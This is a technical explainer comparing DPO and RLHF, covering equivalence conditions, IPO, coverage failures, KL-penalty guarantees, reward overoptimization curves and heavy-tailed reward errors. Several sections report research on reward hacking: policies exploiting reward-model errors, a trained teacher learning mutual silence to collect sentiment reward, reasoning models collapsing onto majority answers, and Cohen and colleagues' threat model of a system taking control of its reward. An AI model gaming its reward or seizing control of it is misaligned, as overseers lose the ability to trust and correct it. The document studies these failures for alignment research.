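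The dialogue test is weaker evidence about PPO. The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred ones. But they couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute, and DPO did about as well.

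These results supported DPO as an alternative that needs less compute, but the comparison depended on how well the team had tuned PPO. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* cites two 2024 studies showing that RLHF could outperform DPO when PPO was properly tuned. Raheja and Pochhi cite findings that PPO also does better when the preference data lack diversity.

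## When does DPO produce the same policy as RLHF?

DPO and RLHF end with the same policy, the tilted distribution for the reward behind people's choices, if five conditions hold:

1. People choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.
2. The reward network can represent their reward, and the policy network can represent its tilted distribution (realizability).
3. The comparisons connect all the responses that the reference policy can produce (coverage). Comparing A with B and B with C is enough, because the two reward gaps add up.
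4. There is enough data for the share of wins in each pair to match people's true preferences.
5. Training finds the exact optimum of each loss.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves the equivalence for idealized versions of both losses. The first condition is about how people behave and affects both methods. The other four can fail even if people behave exactly as the model assumes. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the equivalence needs an implicit reward that is correct for every response, while training can at best make it accurate on average over responses like those in the data.

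### When one response always wins

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and labelers compare them four times. When A won three times, β determined how far the policy moved. If A wins all four, the DPO loss is −log σ( β log( π(A)/π(B) ) ), which keeps falling as π(A) approaches 1, so the best policy always produces A, whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

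This can easily happen by chance. If people prefer A 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that four independent comparisons all favor A. With a single comparison, the observed share is always 0% or 100%.

In practice, a network can't fit every pair separately, and training stops before any gap becomes infinite. β still matters because a pair has little effect on training once the implicit rewards of its two responses differ by about five points. The gap reaches five points when the policy gives A a probability of 73% with β = 5, or 99.3% with β = 1.

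The reward model in RLHF has the same problem in theory, since the reward gap that best fits such pairs is also infinite. But reward models usually underfit these pairs, and developers often regularize the models. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference policy, and DPO loses it by dropping the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes the reward. They start from a general objective that maximizes the average of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty, where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log odds have no upper limit, and raising p from 98% to 99% increases them about as much as raising it from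 50% to 67%. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, which makes the reward a response's chance of beating a random response from the comparison policy. This reward can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

IPO also has a loss that needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Let h be the log-ratio of π to π_ref for the winner minus the same log-ratio for the loser. The loss is

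loss(π) = E[ ( h − 1/(2β) )² ].

The target 1/(2β) comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The target for h is 1/β when the winner is first and 0 when the loser is first. The sum (h − 1/β)² + h² is smallest when h is halfway between the two targets.

The table shows the probability of A under the best policy for the four comparisons.

| Method and result | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
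| DPO, A wins 3 of 4 | 55% | 75% | 99.998% |
| DPO, A wins 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPO, A wins 3 of 4 | 51% | 56% | 92% |
| IPO, A wins 4 of 4 | 52% | 62% | 99.3% |

IPO fixes the infinite gap, but its optimal policy differs from that of RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO gives every pair the same target, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. Repeated labels soften this, as the table shows, but many pairs have only one label. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can have zero IPO loss and still give the losing response a higher probability than the winning one. If the reference policy makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner and β = 0.1, the loser is still 6.7 times as likely at the optimum, which is a normal effect of a strong prior.

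In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) object to both the DPO and IPO losses. Suppose that people prefer A to B 75% of the time and that the reference policy already produces A 75% of the time. If the ideal policy produces each response as often as people prefer it, training should not change the reference policy. But at β = 1, DPO raises A to 90% and IPO raises it to 79%. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve a policy on prompts where the reference is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is ideal. The RLHF optimum also gives A 90% in this example, so the objection applies to the target that RLHF and DPO share.

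### Responses that nobody compared

In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, suppose labelers compare only A and B. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of π(B) to π(A), which should be 1.63 at β = 1. All three policies below have that ratio, so they have the same loss.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum, if the reward model scores C correctly | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
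| DPO by gradient descent, with a separate score for each response | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 |
| Another policy with minimal DPO loss | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.900 |

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove more generally that the DPO loss stays the same if one multiplies the probabilities of all the compared responses by the same factor and spreads the remaining probability over other responses in any way. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out the same gap in IPO, whose loss controls the ratio of two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference, so there is usually more than one optimum.

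The reward model in RLHF isn't trained on comparisons with C either, so its score for C is extrapolated from other comparisons. But RLHF computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, so the penalty accounts for C whenever the policy produces it. DPO doesn't sample responses from the policy during training.

Song and colleagues show how badly DPO can fail here with an example in which the reference policy produces only two of three responses. DPO's implicit rewards for these two are each too low by a small amount e, so their probabilities under the learned policy add up to exp(−e/β) instead of 1. The third response gets the rest, which for e = 0.1 is 10% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. Since the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite, and so is the shortfall on the objective.

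A real language model gives every response nonzero probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be large. If the third response has a reference probability of e^(−100), giving it 10% probability adds about 10 nats to the divergence.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference policy's responses. C is an upper limit on π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every possible policy π, including one that always gives the same response. If the reference policy gives a 100-token response a probability of e^-100, or one nat per token, then C is at least e^100, or about 10^43. The bound therefore guarantees very little for long responses.

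For RLHF, the limit on the ratio has to hold only for policies near the reference. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, because a policy with a larger divergence would do worse than the reference on the KL-regularized objective. RLHF's guarantee is therefore at least as good as DPO's, and often much better.

However, both results are upper bounds, so they don't show how large the difference will be in practice. The ratios near the reference can also be huge. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution can make a response up to e^20 (about 485 million) times as likely as it was under the reference.

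### Why preferred responses can become less likely

One reason DPO training can lower the probability of preferred responses, given in the previous section, is that the implicit reward is negative on average over the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues object that this explains the fall only if preferred responses are typical of the reference policy, and in many datasets the reference policy resembles the preferred and rejected responses combined. They show that the fall can be a sign that training succeeded.

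The paper's example has three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a reward that adds the features with fixed weights. The data compare only the first two responses. The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, which would make the unseen third response the worst, but the argument works if we swap them, giving rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Since the policy uses the same features, we can also infer the third response's reward from the comparisons. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the preferred second response falls from 33% to 1%, and the third rises to 99%. Both RLHF and DPO should therefore move probability away from the two responses in the data.

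Whether a real model generalizes this well is another matter, and the gradient shows how a fall can happen for less welcome reasons. Suppose that increasing one weight in the network raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected response by 2. DPO then reduces this weight, because doing so improves the ratio, and both responses become less likely. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the general condition for one step on one pair. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the preferred response becomes less likely when

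g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖².

A small DPO gradient step can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response only if the gradients of their log-probabilities, g_w and g_l, point in similar directions. This is more likely when the two responses resemble each other. The step still raises the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, because the gap between their log-probabilities grows in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖².

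Training on other pairs can also make a preferred response less likely. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the preferred response and a response similar in meaning became more likely, and the rejected response became less likely. When they trained on many pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, since an update for one response can lower the probability of another.

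Jian and colleagues credit the name "likelihood displacement" to a 2024 paper by Razin and others, whose theory covered one-token responses. Their own theorem predicts that the lost probability tends to go to the response that was already most likely under the model. They tested this by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the question "11 × 12 = ?", with five correct and five incorrect answers. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the response that was most likely before training also gained probability, even though it wasn't among the preferred answers. The test used one question and one small model, so it only illustrates the risk.

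### When a network is too small

Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and B and C 0.25 each, and their rewards are 0, 1 and −3. Nine in ten comparisons are between A and B, the rest are between A and C, and the data is unlimited. A limited reward network has to give B and C the same score, and a limited policy network has to multiply their probabilities by the same factor. With β = 1, the expected rewards are as follows, compared with −0.50 for the reference policy.

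| Policy network | Reward network | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Limited | Flexible | −0.66 | −0.27 |
| Flexible | Limited | 0.54 | −0.66 |
| Limited | Limited | −0.66 | −0.66 |

RLHF does better than DPO when only the policy network is limited. Its reward model assigns C a very low reward, so the policy produces both B and C less often, which is the best the limited network can do. B wins most of the comparisons in DPO's training data, so DPO makes both B and C more likely and ends up with a worse policy than the reference. If the two kinds of comparison were equally common, DPO's expected reward would be −0.39. This is an example of Gopalan and colleagues' result that the reward DPO finds depends on which pairs the developers collected.

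DPO produces a better policy than RLHF when only the reward network is limited, because DPO doesn't use that network. A developer who uses RLHF to train a large policy with a small reward model to save computation therefore risks getting a worse policy than DPO would produce.

The two methods tie in the last row because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Suppose the rewards the network can represent are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, up to a function of the prompt. Then training the reward network is the same problem as DPO. If reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum for the fitted reward, it produces the policy that DPO would have found directly. This holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, because both methods minimize the same loss on the same comparisons.

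The reward network only has to score a finished response, while the policy has to generate one token by token. If scoring is easier, practice is closer to the second row, which favors RLHF, than to the last row, even though developers often start both networks from the same language model.

### When training stops short of the optimum

Either method can fail to reach the exact optimum. In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment test, for example, PPO fell well short of it even when trained on the true reward.

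DPO often has no single optimum. If one response always wins, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, and if some responses never appear in the data, it has many minima. The policy then depends on the optimizer, the network and the stopping point. In the table on coverage above, gradient descent on separate scores leaves C at 0.200 because it raises B's score and lowers A's by equal amounts. The loss does not prevent a network with shared weights from moving C much further.

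Song and colleagues tested DPO on 500 responses with no shared features, only half of which appeared in the data. The unseen responses became more likely on average, although the comparisons contained no evidence for them. Plain gradient descent on a separate score for each response, starting from a uniform policy, could only have made them less likely, so the rise probably came from details of the optimizer or the parametrization.

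Developers also can't rely on the loss to decide when to stop training. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the loss on held-out comparisons is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's output.

### Caution and exploration

Several newer methods have better guarantees than DPO when coverage is poor. Those that train on a fixed dataset use pessimism, which means they avoid responses that the data barely cover, even if the estimated reward is high. Barla and colleagues note that standard RLHF, like DPO, lacks this pessimism because it treats the estimated reward as correct.

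Chi-squared preference optimization, which Huang and others proposed in 2024, adds a second penalty to the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and 1 under the reference policy, so it rises steeply when the policy makes a rare response common. Taking half of this average and giving both penalties the weight β, the optimum satisfies

r(x,y) = β [ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ] + a term that depends only on x.

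The last term cancels, as in DPO, so the DPO loss needs only one change: the ratio plus its logarithm replaces the logarithm.

With a reward range of 2 and β = 0.1, a response can become up to 485 million times as likely as under the reference policy if the KL penalty is used alone. With the extra penalty, the limit is 1 + 2/β, or 21 times. If the reward model badly overrates a strange text with a reference probability of one in a million, KL-regularized RLHF may produce it almost every time, while the new optimum produces it at most 21 times in a million. The same limit applies to a rare response that is excellent.

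According to Barla and colleagues, the method's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. The learned policy should perform nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. But the proof assumes that the responses in the data come from the reference policy, which is often false. For example, UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

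Barla and colleagues' own method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), doesn't need to know where the responses came from. It works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into several equal parts.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a more cautious version of the DPO loss, which estimates a smaller reward gap from the same win rate. Each policy is a small add-on to the same model.
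3. Put the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale, take the lowest value for each response, and rescale the resulting probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose that, after step 2, two policies give A, B and C probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Ignoring the adjustment of scale, the lower probabilities for each response are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. C stays rare because only one policy gives it a high probability. To sample from this distribution, one can draw a response from either policy and keep it with probability equal to the lower value divided by that policy's own probability. Here, 70% of draws are kept, and more draws are needed the more the policies differ.

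The theorem gives PEPO single-policy coverage, but only in a setting with finitely many prompts and responses, where nothing learned about one response carries over to another. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and good results at 34 billion. Generation takes more compute because every policy in the ensemble has to evaluate the text. They also offer a token-by-token approximation, but it does not sample exactly.

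If developers can collect new comparisons during training, optimism may work better than pessimism, because labelers can correct an overestimate once the policy tries the response. Repeating DPO on the policy's own responses isn't always enough. For any β below about 0.087, *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case with one prompt and two responses, where the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Online DPO then has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the optimum for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. It fails because the better response never appears in the comparisons labelers see, and standard RLHF fails for the same reason.

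In each round, XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the log-probability of the reference policy's responses, which pushes the policy toward less familiar text. XPO provably approaches the optimum even if the reference policy doesn't cover good responses, using an amount of data that doesn't grow exponentially in 1/β. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other versions of DPO while using much less preference data.

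### Comparisons of online and offline training

Song and colleagues cite three empirical studies from 2024 that favor online training. The first repeatedly found that online methods beat offline ones, tested several explanations, and concluded that sampling from the current policy is indispensable. The second found that PPO beat DPO, and the third recommended combining a DPO-style loss with sampling from the policy.

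The reward model behind these results learned from the same kind of fixed comparisons as DPO, so its scores for new responses add no information about what people want. If online training still does better without new labels, the reason must be how it uses the existing ones.

Song and colleagues tested one possible reason with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds one penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is on the policy's KL divergence from the reference, computed on responses sampled from the policy during training. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

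| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

The drop in divergence is clear at both model sizes, but the improvement in win rate is convincing only for the larger model. When trained for five passes over the data instead of one, DPO also drifted further from the reference model than HyPO did. On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

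HyPO's win rates on summaries were still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty explains only part of DPO's disadvantage. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better to new responses. That would fit the case where the reward network is flexible enough but the policy network isn't.

Comparing methods that use no reference policy gives another reason not to infer practical results from the algebra. SimPO, a popular offline method, resembles DPO but uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward and requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show that the same steps that lead from RLHF to DPO also lead to the core of SimPO if the KL penalty is replaced with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. The averaging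 and the margin are practical additions. They also trained Pythia models online with this entropy-regularized objective on the Reddit summaries.

SimPO works well offline, but its online version often overoptimized, with the learned reward rising as the summaries got worse. At 2.8 billion parameters, no setting of the entropy bonus beat the supervised model, even at low learning rates, while RLHF with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate at least ten times as high. At 1 billion parameters, a low learning rate gave stable training and better summaries, but the results were about as good without the entropy bonus. Each setting had only one run, so the differences between model sizes may be noise.

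## What does the KL penalty guarantee when the reward is wrong?

Developers use the KL penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. If this works, responses that the reference policy almost never gives should stay rare. KL divergence limits how common such a response can become, but the limit is looser than one might expect.

### Rare events

Take any kind of response that one would want to avoid, and suppose that it has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained policy. Then

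KL(π || π_ref) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1−q) log( (1−q)/(1−p) ).

The right side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The inequality follows from an identity in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with noisy rewards. The full divergence equals the right side, plus q times the divergence within the bad responses, plus 1−q times the divergence within the rest. The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero if training scales all probabilities within each group by the same factor, so a policy can reach the limit exactly.

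The table gives the highest possible q for several KL budgets.

| KL budget (nats) | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% |

Making the event a thousand times rarer helps little, because the KL divergence needed to raise its probability grows only with log(1/p). Guaranteeing that a one-in-a-million event stays below one in a thousand would require a limit under 0.006 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their sentiment task. The objective also averages the divergence over prompts, so a limit of 5 nats allows 500 nats on 1% of prompts if the divergence is zero on the rest.

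These figures are worst cases over all policies within a budget. If the reward is bounded, the earlier limit on how much more likely a response can become also applies to the exact optimum. For a reward of 0 or 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, gives this limit as a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this could raise a response's probability from one in a million to 2%.

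A KL budget also limits how far average quality can move, if extreme quality is rare enough. For a reward that is normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviation s, the tilted distribution with divergence K gains s√(2K), as calculated earlier. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that no policy with the same divergence can gain more. They bound the gain by K/t + ts²/2 for any positive t, and this bound reaches its minimum, s√(2K), at t = √(2K)/s. The same limit applies to decreases. If true quality is normally distributed under the reference, a policy with a divergence of 10 nats can be at most 4.5 standard deviations worse than the reference on average. This guarantee is weak, because only about four in a million of the reference policy's responses are that bad.

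### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens between these extremes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, and then optimized a policy against each one.

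The gold reward first rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold beyond the peak, the gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

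Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold reward fell more slowly. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

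Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement-learning runs without a KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher learned reward at a given divergence, but the gold reward at that divergence didn't improve. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as early stopping would. This is consistent with the theory, because π* has the highest learned reward of any policy at its divergence, but not necessarily the highest true reward. They cautioned that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slowed the drift in all their runs, and they did not know why that seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

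Later work has reproduced the rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline.

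The largest recent test is about data. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that optimization could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The theory in the paper bounds the gain by

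s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2uM) } ),

where u is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a divergence of about log(uM), there is nothing more to gain. On this account, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

The theory treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. Its reward model is the exact average of true reward given the labels, so optimizing it can't lower the expected true reward. The theory therefore explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. In the experiments, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt instead of training a policy, so they did not retest whether a penalty during training helps.

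One recent result suggests that the choice of reference policy during training can matter even when the final target is the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two schedules for summarization. One replaces the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals and keeps β fixed. The other keeps the original reference and uses β/i in the i-th interval. If every interval reached its optimum, the two would produce the same policies, for the same reason that updating twice on a reward is equivalent to halving β. In practice, resetting the reference gave better gold rewards, possibly because the penalty then keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous interval.

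### Errors with heavy tails

How badly the KL penalty can fail depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with positive t. Power laws are an example. If U is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε above zero there is a policy with an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof constructs one:

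1. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and scale down everything else.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of responses now has a reward of at least t.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) log(1/P(U > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases.

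Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x above 1, and take c = 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises the chance of a reward above t from one in a billion to 1%. The average reward rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the average reward still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, e^(−x), the logarithm in step 4 equals t, so the divergence stays near c nats whatever the threshold.

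A policy like this changes almost none of the reference policy's responses. If V is light-tailed, its average under the policy must approach its average under the reference as the divergence approaches zero. The learned reward can therefore be arbitrarily high with no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues show that the argument carries over to language models, because adding a token is deterministic and the reward depends only on the finished text. For the tilted distribution, Z is infinite for every β, so the objective has no optimum.

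If X and V are instead independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the true utility of the optimal policy increases without limit as β approaches zero. Adding rewards multiplies their tilts, so under independence the optimal policy tilts V exactly as it would if the reward model made no errors, and the errors only add to the divergence. If V and X are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy raises the mean of V by 1/β and has a divergence of 1/β². A perfect reward model would give the same mean with half the divergence. Strictly, the result needs tails that fall faster than every exponential, as those of a normal distribution do, because with an exponential tail Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

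Kwa and colleagues find the same split between heavy and light tails when, instead of penalizing KL divergence, they keep only the responses whose learned reward is above a rising threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, the average of V returns to its starting value if the error is heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if the error is independent and light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether rewards from two open reward models have heavy or light tails. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one, the 7-billion-parameter Starling, to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are a poor model of a reference policy. These tests concern the tail of U, since nobody can observe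 X directly. A light tail for U suggests a light tail for X but doesn't prove it.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling rates very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 in reward (the paper prints 0.02571). Favoring ordinary high-scoring responses would gain far more reward at the same divergence, so this exploit isn't worth the divergence it requires. A better search might still find an exploit that requires less.

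Kwa and colleagues note that a model that writes texts of limited length has finitely many responses, so its reward is bounded and can be heavy-tailed only approximately. The low-divergence policies in the theorem exist, but training may not find them, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both become very large. They add that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe but can introduce another error, for example in a trading system whose designers care about rare, huge losses.

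Independence is the assumption less likely to hold in practice. In one of the paper's examples, V is standard normal, and the error has a wide normal distribution when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages to zero at every level of V and has a light tail. Yet selecting for a high U mostly selects for large errors, and V approaches 1 (0 according to the paper) instead of growing without limit.

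Kwa and colleagues also favor this dependence as an explanation of the curves that Gao and colleagues found. With independent normal errors, gold reward should keep rising, only more slowly than learned reward. It fell in the experiments, so the responses that the reward model overrated most must have been worse than average in other ways. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far with imperfect rewards.

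### Imitation as an anchor

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is safe. In practice, it is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a policy that stays close to this model also stays close to how people behave.

Keeping a policy close to an imitator of a trusted person doesn't in general keep it close to the person, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator takes it with probability 1%. Then KL(person || imitator) is only about 0.01. If the trained policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy || imitator) is zero, but KL(policy || person) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what the person never does. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward divergence, KL(person || imitator), which gives little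 weight to actions the person doesn't take, and the RLHF penalty controls KL(policy || imitator), but neither limits KL(policy || person).

More training data might seem to solve this by making the imitator more accurate. The main theorem gives a reason for doubt. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person acts and gives a hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its program. Suppose that some event E, which has never happened before, now occurs. For any value below the best achievable one, some policy exceeds that value on a given utility function while its KL divergence from the imitator, over its whole remaining lifetime, is at most proportional to

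Δ = d + K(utility function) + K(E) + K(v ξ).

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, v is the value to exceed, ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, and d is a constant. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe the person, and add an instruction to start maximizing the utility function once E has happened.
2. The instruction takes Δ extra bits, so the new program's prior weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the old one.
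3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart.
4. When E does happen, the imitator still gives a share of about 2^(−Δ) to the possibility that the person will now behave like this. A policy that does so pays for that share once.

If the instruction took 20 bits, its share would be about one in a million and the switch would add about 14 nats to the KL divergence, however long the policy kept acting. The bound doesn't depend on what the people in the data did or how safe they were. More data makes simple new events harder to find, which raises K(E), but K(E) grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

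Cohen and colleagues worry about a system that has an imperfect reward and could get nearly the maximum only by taking control of the reward. For such a system, a nearly optimal policy is dangerous, and the KL limit would not exclude it. They don't recommend replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, because it behaves worse. If the reference policy never takes a harmful action, a total-variation limit of 0.1 still allows that action 10% of the time, whereas any finite KL limit keeps its probability at zero.

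The size of Δ matters a lot here. Cohen and colleagues describe d as small, since it covers only the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even 1,000 bits would allow the switch to use about 700 nats of KL divergence, far more than typical budgets. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and no one can run the ideal imitator because it is uncomputable.

They looked for a milder version of the problem in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, served as the reference policy and also wrote the student's side of a 256-token conversation. A second policy wrote the teacher's side and was rewarded when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. They found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune, so they built a network that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

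The trained teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, making mutual silence a safe source of reward. The policy used much of its KL budget at the start of the conversation. Once a few empty turns had set the pattern, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing it added almost no KL divergence. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

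When conversations were longer but the total KL budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a related weakness in reasoning models that earn reward for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, changing only the few tokens of the final answer adds much less to it than changing the reasoning. The model can therefore collapse onto one answer while its overall divergence stays small.

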